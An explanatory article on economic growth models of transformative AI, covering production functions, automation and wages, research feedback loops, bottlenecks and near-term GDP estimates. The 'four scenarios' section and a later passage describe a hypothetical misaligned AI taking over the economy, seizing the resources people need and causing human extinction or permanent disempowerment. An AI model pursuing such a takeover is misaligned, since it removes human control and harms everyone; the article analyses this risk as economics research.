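# Macroeconomic growth models of aligned and misaligned AI

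## Growth models and the scenarios they compare

A growth model is a short set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over years and decades. Economists built the first ones to explain why income in rich countries keeps rising so steadily. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) shows that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1880s. A small group of economists now uses the same equations to study transformative AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people and so could replace all human labour. In some of their models, growth speeds up tenfold or more, which is called a growth explosion. In others, the AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival, and people lose control of the economy or die out.

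### Output, machines and labour

The central equation is the production function, which relates quantities of inputs to a quantity of output. Economists usually write it Y = F(K, L), where Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A common version is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). In this version, output doubles if capital and labour both double, but rises by only 26% if capital alone doubles, because the same number of people works with twice the equipment. The exponent of one third matches the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey that explains these tools to non-economists, put that share at about a third throughout the developed world.

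Each year people save part of output and turn it into new machines, while some old machines wear out, so the change in the capital stock K equals saving minus depreciation. If a country produces 100, saves 20 and owns capital worth 300, of which 5% wears out each year, it loses 15 to depreciation and starts the next year with 305. With the production function above, capital grows more slowly over time, because each additional machine adds less output than the last while depreciation rises in proportion to the stock. Eventually saving only replaces the capital that wears out.

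Saving alone therefore cannot explain two centuries of growth, but technology can. It multiplies the inputs in the equation: Y = F(AK, BL). If a new program lets every clerk do the work of two, B doubles, and 1,000 clerks count as 2,000. Trammell and Korinek (2023) attribute the developed world's growth of about 2% a year to a steady rise in B, or labour-augmenting technology, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of the survey.

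How easily machines can stand in for people is a separate matter, and the forecasts of explosive growth depend on it. The measure is the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more machines relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions; the survey's examples are left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels. At infinity one input serves exactly as well as the other, and firms buy whichever is cheaper. To see what the number does, hold labour fixed and multiply the machines by 100, in a production function that starts with equal amounts of both and gives them equal weight:

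| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | about 30 times |
| Infinite | about 50 times |

In the first row, no number of machines could more than double output, because labour is a bottleneck, an input that nothing can replace and that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity between them is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If capital and labour are substitutes, saving and building machines can in principle sustain growth on their own, though the exact threshold can be somewhat above 1, depending on the model. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing that the elasticity between capital and labour is 1 or less today. Transformative AI would raise it, because a machine that can do every job is by definition a close substitute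 for a worker.

Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in income. At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years. At 10%, a rate that Jones (2023) uses in *The A.I. Dilemma* to illustrate a very successful AI, it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 30% in under three. Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 30% a year, the same rise would take eleven years. A 30% rate is near the top of what Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect output growth in a fully automated economy to approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30% a year. This assumes that energy and the other hardware that computers need stay plentiful, and they call the alternatives, in both directions, highly speculative.

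### Wellbeing, time and survival

An economy can produce a great deal without benefiting people, so the models that compare futures rank them by human wellbeing. Economists imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who acts on behalf of everyone, and ask which future the planner would choose. This approach requires three more components.

One is a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. The standard form is

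u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption and θ is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. (When θ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C.) If a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half when θ is 1 and to a quarter when θ is 2. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. Take θ = 2, and let C = 1 stand for bare subsistence, as Growiec and Prettner do. Ten times subsistence then gives a wellbeing of 0.9, a hundred times gives 0.99, and no amount of wealth reaches 1. With θ = 1 the same step from ten to a hundred doubles wellbeing, from 2.3 to 4.6.

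θ therefore strongly affects how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth. These models assign death a value of zero, so a ceiling on utility limits what a growth explosion can add, while extinction still takes away the full value of a life. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, in line with most estimates, and test values from 0.7 to 2. But the estimates describe individuals, and they admit that nobody knows whether a person's wish to smooth consumption over time is much of a guide to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction.

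The planner also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future. At 2% a year, wellbeing 35 years from now has half the weight of wellbeing today, and wellbeing a century from now about 14%. The choice of rate is contentious because it mixes impatience with views about what one generation owes the next. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5%, which give wellbeing a century from now anywhere from 82% to less than 1% of the weight of wellbeing today. They do not use zero because, without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value and automatically beats every future that ends. The discount rate is different from an interest rate, which is the price borrowers pay lenders, although it helps to determine interest rates.

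Finally, there is the chance that nobody will be alive. A hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard m, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−mt). A hazard of 1% a year leaves a 67% chance of surviving 40 years and about a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%. Any constant hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually, after an average of 1/m years (a century, at 1%). Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough.

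Put together, the planner's objective is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) · M(t) dt,

where ρ is the discount rate and M(t) is the probability of survival up to time t. In words: take the wellbeing of each future year, shrink it by the discount weight, shrink it again by the chance that people are still there, and add up all the years. If wellbeing stayed constant for ever, a planner with a discount rate of 2% would value the whole future at 50 times the wellbeing of one year. Add an extinction hazard of 1% a year and the figure drops to 33. A constant hazard works exactly like an addition to the discount rate.

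### The four scenarios

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures as a decision tree. The first fork is whether transformative AI arrives within the period considered. The forecasts they collect put its arrival between 2027 and 2047. If it does not arrive, narrower kinds of AI may add something to growth, but in Growiec and Prettner's calculations output grows at 1.75% a year, close to the historical rate, and AI creates no risk of extinction.

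If transformative AI arrives, people may still make the important decisions. Growth would then be faster than today but not explosive, because everything else would have to wait for managers, ministers and generals to decide at human speed.

The other two scenarios begin with an AI takeover, in which AI comes to make the economy's key decisions and people can no longer reverse this. A takeover need not be violent. Growiec and Prettner think competition could bring it about, as firms hand over more and more decisions to cut costs and those that hesitate fall behind. If the AI in charge is aligned, it directs a fully automated economy towards human wellbeing, growth explodes, and people enjoy the proceeds. For this to happen, the AI must also be corrigible, meaning that its goals can change when they prove mistaken. If the AI is misaligned, the economy may grow just as fast, but the output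 serves some other end, and the AI takes the energy and materials that people need to live. People then die out or lose all power for good. Growiec and Prettner assign a probability to each point where the scenarios diverge and combine these into p(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Of the four, the scenario of transformative AI under human control seems the least settled. It avoids a growth explosion only if machines cannot substitute for people in high-level decisions as long as people insist on making them. In the models that Trammell and Korinek survey, growth takes off once machines can replace labour in production, regardless of who makes the high-level decisions. The claim that AI is dangerous only if it takes over is also a simplification. Growiec and Prettner say that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, while Jones's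 2025 lecture slides list people using AI to design a lethal virus as one of two main routes to catastrophe.

AI companies often use "alignment" in a narrower sense than Growiec and Prettner do. When engineers tune a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, so that it is more helpful and gives fewer offensive or dangerous replies, they commonly call the result better aligned. Growiec and Prettner use the word to describe whether a powerful agent's goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of people. In their equations, an aligned AI is one whose objective function agrees with the planner's. A chatbot that is aligned in the narrower sense could fail to meet this definition if someone put it in charge of an economy.

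### How the question entered economics

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) was the first thorough test of an AI-driven takeoff against economic data. In its model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. With an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 simulated years. Nordhaus then checked American data for seven signs of such a takeoff and found two: a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology within the capital stock. Both were rising so slowly that the takeoff looked a century or more away. The model did not include extinction, although the paper briefly discusses how superintelligent machines would treat people. Trammell and Korinek concluded in 2020 that explosive growth had received "relatively little direct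 attention" from economists, largely because the profession preferred models in which long-run growth is constant. AI catastrophe was missing altogether. They attributed this less to preference than to the existing models, which offered no obvious way for cheaper or more productive machines to endanger anyone. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2022) still listed the singularity and existential risk among the topics that economists neglected, and called both science fiction while urging the profession to study them.

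In 2016 Jones modelled how a society should trade growth against technologies that cost lives, and in 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner extended that model to dangers that threaten all of humanity. Jones then combined AI-driven growth and AI-driven extinction in one model in *The AI Dilemma*, a paper of November 2023 that a leading journal published in 2024. In 2025 he asked how much a society should spend to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 version of their paper, added AI takeover, the different ways an AI's goals can go wrong, and the possibility that extinction comes long after the AI has taken charge. According to its publication record, the revised survey by Trammell and Korinek, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, grew from a September 2025 draft with a passage on dangerous AI that cites Jones's papers. That draft also reports that Nordhaus's tests,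 updated to 2025, still show no sign of a takeoff. Trammell and Korinek do not find this very reassuring, because a takeoff that began with automated research would show up in economic data only shortly before it happened.

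## How replacing human labour raises the growth rate

Machines have long been replacing human labour without speeding up growth. Jones points out that engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet all spread during the past 150 years, while American growth stayed at about 2% a year. In the simplest models of automation, both growth and the share of income going to owners of capital should have risen. A model in which AI multiplies the growth rate must also fit this record. The usual explanation is that replacing part of human labour makes the rest more productive, which gives steady growth, while replacing all of it removes the limit that labour places on output.

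### Growth while people are still needed

Jones's slides model the steady case. Output comes from many tasks that are complements, and machines do some while people do the rest. Suppose machines take over half of the human tasks and the number of workers stays the same. Each remaining human task now has twice as many workers, and half as many human tasks limit total output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, the two effects multiply, and output can rise fourfold. Automation then works like labour-augmenting technology. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, output grows by 2% a year in the long run (1% divided by one minus the elasticity). Workers can keep two thirds of all income as their tasks dwindle, because those tasks are scarce and nothing gets made without them. Jones cautions that the result is exact only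 when machines do nearly everything, so it may not describe today's economy.

Once the last human task is gone, the number of workers no longer matters, and output can grow through the building of machines alone.

### Hardware and software

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, replace the usual division between capital and labour with one taken from physics. Making anything requires physical action and instructions for that action. They call everything that acts hardware (X) and everything that instructs software (S):

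Y = F(X, S), with X = L + K and S = H + Ψ.

Here hardware consists of human physical labour, L, and physical capital, K, while software consists of human thinking, H, and computer programs, Ψ. In a bakery, the oven and the baker's arms are hardware, while the recipe and the baker's sense of when the bread is done are software. A mixing machine can replace the baker's arms, and a program could replace the baker's judgement, but more ovens cannot replace knowing how to bake. People and machines are substitutes within each group, and the two groups are complements.

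The two kinds of software grow for different reasons. Human thinking is H = A·h·N, where N is the number of people, h is their average skill and A is the stock of technical knowledge. Digital software is Ψ = A·ψ·χK, where ψ is the quality of the algorithms and χK is the part of capital that consists of computers. By saving, an economy can build more computers per person, but it cannot increase the number of human minds per person. A program can run on all the added computers because copying it costs almost nothing.

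Before about 1800, muscle and land limited output. Engines removed that limit. The supply of machines then grew faster than the supply of human thinking, so thinking became the scarce input. In a mature industrial economy, capital and output per worker both grow at the same rate as A, the knowledge that makes human thinking more productive.

Under full automation, programs can do all the thinking. As capital accumulates, the human part of S becomes negligible, and

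Y ≈ F(K, AψχK) = K · F(1, Aψχ) ≈ a·K.

The middle step uses constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, so we can factor out K. The remaining term is the output of one unit of hardware as its software improves. Even with perfect software, one machine can produce only a limited amount, so this term levels off at a constant, a. Output is then proportional to capital and grows at the same rate.

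Under partial automation, at least one essential thinking task still needs a person. Programs and people are then complements, and output approaches F(K, γAhN), where γ is a constant. Growth falls back to the growth rate of A, no matter how many computers the economy has.

American data from 1968 to 2019 fit the first part of this story. Growiec and colleagues estimate that digital software grew by 4.8% a year, human thinking and physical capital by 2.8% each, and human physical labour by 0.8%. But software's share of the capital stock rose by only five percentage points in half a century, to 48%. The split between software and other capital is rough, because they had to assume that people in manual jobs use equipment with less software in it. No data on partial automation can show whether the last human tasks will be automated. The model also assumes that energy, raw materials and data never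 run short.

### Twenty years in each case

This example shows how much growth depends on the last human task. Output is Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/S), where X is hardware and S is software. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and all three quantities start at 100. Knowledge grows by 1.75% a year, the rate Growiec and Prettner use for a world without an AI takeover.

| Who does the essential thinking | Yearly growth of capital | Capital after 20 years | Output after 20 years |
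|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.75% | 141 | 141 |
| People | 20% | 3,834 | 273 |
| Machines | 20% | 3,834 | about 4,500 |
| Machines | 30% | 19,005 | about 22,300 |

In the second row, the economy has 38 times as much hardware but just under three times the output. Because the extra machines add so little, investment would slow until the economy returned to the path in the first row. In the third row, the same machines also do the cognitive work, and output rises 45-fold. Nearly all of this increase comes from the extra capital. Better programs add another 17%, an effect that fades as each machine approaches its maximum output.

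The growth rates of capital in the table are assumptions, and full automation does not make capital grow at 20%. In the previous section's example, the economy had capital of 300 and output of 100. It saved 20 and lost 15 to wear, so its capital grew by 1.7% a year. If output became proportional to capital at that same ratio, the economy could keep growing at 1.7% forever without new technology, but this would be no faster than today's growth. To reach 20%, it would have to save 75 of its output of 100.

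Explosive growth therefore requires machines that earn back their cost quickly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats the cost of building a system that can do one worker's job as a key number. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year, and its owners reinvest half of the earnings in more systems. The stock of artificial workers then grows by 25% a year before depreciation, even if technology does not improve.

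Growiec and Prettner derive their 20 to 30% range differently, from the historical improvement of computer chips. In the hardware-software model, a chip that does more calculations with the same energy counts as more capital, so the same saving makes K grow faster. But K also includes buildings, power plants and robots. In the American data of Growiec and colleagues, hardware as a whole became more expensive in real terms, although computers became far cheaper. The 20 to 30% range applies to the whole economy only if computers come to dominate the capital stock or the rest of it starts to get cheaper in the same way.

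### How fast computing capacity is growing

AI hardware is growing much faster than 30% a year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the computing power of all AI chips in existence has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. An economy that grew 2.5-fold a year would be about 90 million times larger after 20 years, so these figures cannot serve as long-run growth rates.

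These figures cover only AI chips, whereas Growiec and Prettner's range refers to general-purpose computing and robots. AI chips are a recent kind of hardware, and spending on them has been rising from a low base. If buyers double their budgets and each dollar buys 25% more computing, purchases rise 2.5-fold. Once AI chips reach their maximum share of investment, budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, and only the 25% gain in computing per dollar can keep purchases growing faster than that.

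Sales also differ from the stock of machines, K. A country with 100 chips that buys 10 this year and 25 next year increases its purchases 2.5-fold, but its stock grows only 23%, from 110 to 135. Epoch AI's figure for agents instead measures how much work the chips can do. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, distinguishes gains from better software, which improve every existing chip at once, from gains from better hardware, which improve only new chips. In the hardware-software model, better algorithms raise ψ, which increases output per machine until it approaches a ceiling.

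The historical growth rate of computing capacity is uncertain. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives figures for the world's computing capacity that imply growth of about 29% a year from 1980 to 2007. Growiec and colleagues quote 58% a year for general-purpose computing since the 1980s, though both cite the same 2011 study. Twenty years of growth at 58% would multiply output more than 9,000-fold, compared with 190-fold at 30%. The claim that growth would follow hardware is better supported than any particular estimate of the rate.

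### Wages on the way to full automation

Under full automation, people's contribution shrinks towards zero as a share of output, but a worker's pay could still rise or fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to perform every task that people can.

One model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding numbers ranks low, while walking over rough ground ranks high, though people do it easily. As computing improves, a frontier moves up the ranking. Machines can do the tasks below it as well as people can, and only people can do the tasks above it. All the tasks are complements.

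Each advance of the automation frontier has two opposing effects on wages. It raises output, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do, and this makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers wages. With a fixed stock of capital, the first effect is larger early on and the second is larger later, so wages rise and then fall. They stop falling when the automated share of tasks equals K/(K + L), which is 91% with ten units of capital for every unit of labour. Beyond that point there are too few human tasks to employ everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. In Korinek and Suh's calculation of this case, with an elasticity of 0.2, total wages climb until machines do about 80% of the tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%,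 so a long rise in wages is not evidence against a later collapse.

Saving raises the threshold, because more capital makes labour scarcer, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. The distribution of task difficulty largely decides the race. If there is no hardest task, some work always remains for people, and wages can grow for ever provided that automation is not too fast. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

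| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Above 18% | none, and wages fall to the floor |

Up to 9%, faster automation is good for workers. Above that, capital cannot keep up.

If human tasks do have a maximum difficulty, the automation frontier eventually passes it, and wages then collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. In both, output eventually grows by 18% a year, compared with about 2% when automation continues at its usual pace. Under their parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, and households come to save 56% of output. If households saved only 20%, the fully automated economy would not grow, because their investment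 would only replace the 10% of machines that wear out each year.

In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. Reserving enough jobs, such as priest or judge, for people can have a similar effect.

### Wages once machines can do everything

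Restrepo reaches a more favourable conclusion about workers. In his model, AGI can do any work given enough computing power, though automating it is not always worthwhile. He separates work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy or running logistics, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. Machines eventually take part in all essential work, while some supplementary work may stay with people because automating it would waste computing power.

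When computers can replace human labour, output becomes the sum of what computers produce and what people add, and it grows at the same rate as computing power. Automated research could raise that rate further. A worker's labour is worth the cost of the computing it saves. If the computing needed to do a bookkeeper's job costs $40,000 a year, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than that. The same cap applies to supplementary work. Wages stop growing in line with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

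Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If wages fell lower, workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as before, and earn their old wages.

This result and Korinek and Suh's seem to conflict because they start from different baselines. Restrepo's baseline is an earlier economy with no computing power, where human skill is the only scarce input. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where no task is automated. Today's workers earn more than that because they work with machines, most of which belong to someone else. To earn as much in the zone, they would have to take those machines with them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the sum of wages and income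 from such resources would still rise, but people who own only their labour might not share in that rise. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even though human tasks never run out.

How the transition affects workers depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if the limit is computing power, workers move gradually out of automated tasks and total wages rise smoothly. If computing is plentiful and the limit is better algorithms, each breakthrough automates a task all at once, and pay for particular skills can drop suddenly.

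Restrepo's figures suggest that computing will be scarce for some time. He puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second and the world's computing capacity at 10^21, based on a 2023 count. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times that capacity. Computing capacity would close an 80,000-fold gap in about 43 years if it grew 30% a year, and in about 12 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Machines may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, which would shorten both times.

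Physical work could delay the point at which labour's share of income reaches zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that manual tasks need much more computation than office tasks. Labour's share then falls in two steps, to about half when machines take over thinking and to zero when they take over physical work. The second step happens by year 100 in the paper's example. This timing means little, because the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers, but the share would fall in two steps whenever robots lag far behind software.

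### The same equation for either kind of AI

None of this depends on whether the AI is aligned. The production function has terms for machines, programs, knowledge and people, but not for anyone's goals. Growiec and Prettner use the same rule for capital growth whether the AI is aligned or misaligned, and a robot adds as much to output whether the AI spends that output on people or on something else. Goals can still affect growth through the share of output that the AI reinvests. A patient AI would reinvest more, so the economy would grow faster, whether or not the AI cared about people.

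The wage results depend on competitive markets as well as on the production function. Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, assume that these markets pay workers what they add to output, but a misaligned AI in control of the economy would have no obvious reason to keep them going.

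## Whether automated research speeds growth further or bottlenecks hold it back

The hardware-software examples assume that technical knowledge grows by 1.75% a year no matter who does the research. This assumption is hard to defend once machines can do all thinking work, including research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The paper notes that chip design already has such a loop, since better chips power the tools engineers use to design chips, yet growth stayed steady. A loop permanently speeds up growth only if it more than offsets the rising difficulty of research.

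### How research produces ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function. In the notation of *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the yearly increase in ideas. A is the stock of ideas so far (for AI research, the quality of the software), and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, while below 1 some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of ideas:

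g = E^λ / A^β.

With both exponents at 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but by the time knowledge has doubled, the growth rate has fallen back to its original level. Ideas therefore grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at rate n, ideas grow at (λ/β) × n in the long run. Economists call this version of the theory semi-endogenous. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists the main papers on AI and growth, and nearly all of them use this version.

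The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. If a country raises its research effort by 1% and keeps it there, its stock of ideas will eventually be λ/β percent higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of 0.35 for the whole economy, based on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by almost 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year.

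### When growth accelerates without limit

Now let AI do all the research. Keep the number of computers fixed, and suppose that software twice as good does twice as much research on them. Effort is then proportional to the quality of the software, E = cA, and the growth rate becomes

g = c^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1), every improvement in the software raises the growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. If the two are equal, software improves at a constant rate. If β is larger, software keeps improving but more and more slowly, because problems get harder faster than the workforce grows.

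The two cases below fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In both, λ is 1 and software initially improves at a rate of 50% a year. β is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

| Year | Software quality, λ/β = 1.25 | Growth rate | Software quality, λ/β = 0.83 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 7.6 | 33% |
| 9 | 100,000 | 500% | 25 | 26% |
| 10 | no finite value | no finite value | 32 | 25% |

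In the first case, the first doubling takes about 16 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Economists call the end point a singularity. In the second case, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Software still improves 32-fold in a decade, so an AI research workforce can matter a great deal even when the condition fails.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the first case describes a process that speeds up until something outside the equation stops it, perhaps a shortage of chips or a limit on how good an algorithm can be. The date is also sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the singularity from year 10 to year 20. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* criticises the equation for giving a single date with no measure of its uncertainty.

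The economy-wide ratio of 0.35 is far below 1, so a feedback loop through research in general would fade. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself, whereas automating production would. Growth could still be explosive, because software may offer better returns than the average field and progress in one field can help research in another.

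### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which discoveries and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better AI software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

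A two-field example shows why the loops have to be added up. Suppose the returns to research are 0.83 in software and 0.35 in chips, AI does all the research in both, and the amount of research it can do equals software quality times chip quality. If research effort rises by 1% and stays there, software eventually improves by 0.83% and chips by 0.35%, so the amount of research AI can do rises by 1.18%. That is more than the original 1%, so growth accelerates, even though neither field would accelerate it alone. If some of the extra output also goes to buying more chips, the total rises further.

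In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The 5% is surprisingly low, since people would still do nearly all other research. In the two-field example, AI that did 5% of chip research would add only about 0.02 to the total. A singularity within six years therefore probably depends on high returns in software research, the economic loop, or both. The returns in software are hard to estimate because AI companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell which produced the progress.

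### The tasks that improve least

These equations treat research as a single activity that AI either does or does not do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide production and research into many tasks. If the tasks are complements, the essential tasks that improve least limit overall growth. The chapter connects this to the economist William Baumol's observation that farming and manufacturing became very productive and then shrank as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to speed up, such as teaching and nursing, took a growing share of spending. Rapid progress in one part of the economy makes its output cheap, so further progress there matters less.

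To see how strong the effect is, suppose half of all tasks become free, so that the economy can have as much of their output as it wants. If the amount of labour in the other half stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, labour there doubles and output rises by a further factor of two.

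| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

If tasks substitute only weakly for one another, making half of the economy's work free would leave people two to four times richer. If they substitute strongly, the free tasks could replace the others, and there would be no limit to the gains. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in their model, which is on the weak side of the dividing line at 1, and report that published estimates fall on both sides of that line. The higher estimates come from comparisons between occupations. It is unclear how well any of the estimates would hold after such a large change, since nobody has observed an economy in which half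 of the tasks were free.

Past growth in computing power supports the lower elasticities. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) and its journal version point out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one had in the 1970s. Jones adds that its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to compute, which limits the gains. Suppose computing accounted for 2% of spending and became 100 million times more plentiful. Output would rise by 2% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 45% with an elasticity of 1.

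Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. This is consistent with a simple calculation in which most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move freely, making 50% of tasks free raises output 4-fold, making 90% free raises it 100-fold, and making 99% free raises it 10,000-fold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, try to measure how fast this process has gone. They apply a task-based model to American growth over the past 70 years, and to selected industries over the past 40. The data do not show directly which tasks machines took over, so Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks were, on average, the ones with the highest labour costs. According to a summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation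 explains about half of past growth under this assumption.

Jones and Tonetti then use these findings to simulate the future, with weak links in both production and research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), a critical reply, reports that output in their simulation is about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The same model can also produce much faster growth. In its fastest case, which Jones and Tonetti label "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Even economists who take bottlenecks seriously can therefore get very different results, depending on how fast they assume automation proceeds and machines improve.

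Jones's formula for steady automation leads to the same conclusion. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and by 20% if they take over 10%. Cutting the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers that 20% only to 12.5%. Bottlenecks limit what a given amount of automation can achieve, but they do not prevent fast growth while the set of human tasks is shrinking fast. In Davidson and colleagues' model, too, growth still becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated quickly enough.

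### Estimates for the coming years

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of work is exposed to AI and that companies can profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks, he estimates that AI saves 27% of labour costs, which is about 14.4% of total costs because labour makes up just over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

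The multiplication is valid for small changes, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Suppose AI affected half of all tasks, companies adopted it for 80% of those, and it saved 40% of total costs. The same formula would give 16%, or 24 times Acemoglu's estimate. His cost savings come from experiments with early chatbots, which helped people draft text and answer customers. Those inputs now look dated, at least for software work, because agents can complete most of a task from a single instruction. The calculation also has no term for AI that does research. It is best read as an estimate for narrow AI with the abilities and adoption that looked plausible in about 2023.

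Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an economic model in September 2026 that lets readers choose the inputs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for the American economy in 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP in 2030, trillions of dollars at 2025 prices | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
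| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. Korinek and colleagues, who wrote the technical report behind the scenarios, place Acemoglu's estimate slightly below the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Anthropic thinks this would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Workers as a group would earn roughly $20 trillion in either the modest or the extreme scenario, so nearly all the additional output in the extreme scenario would go to the owners of capital.

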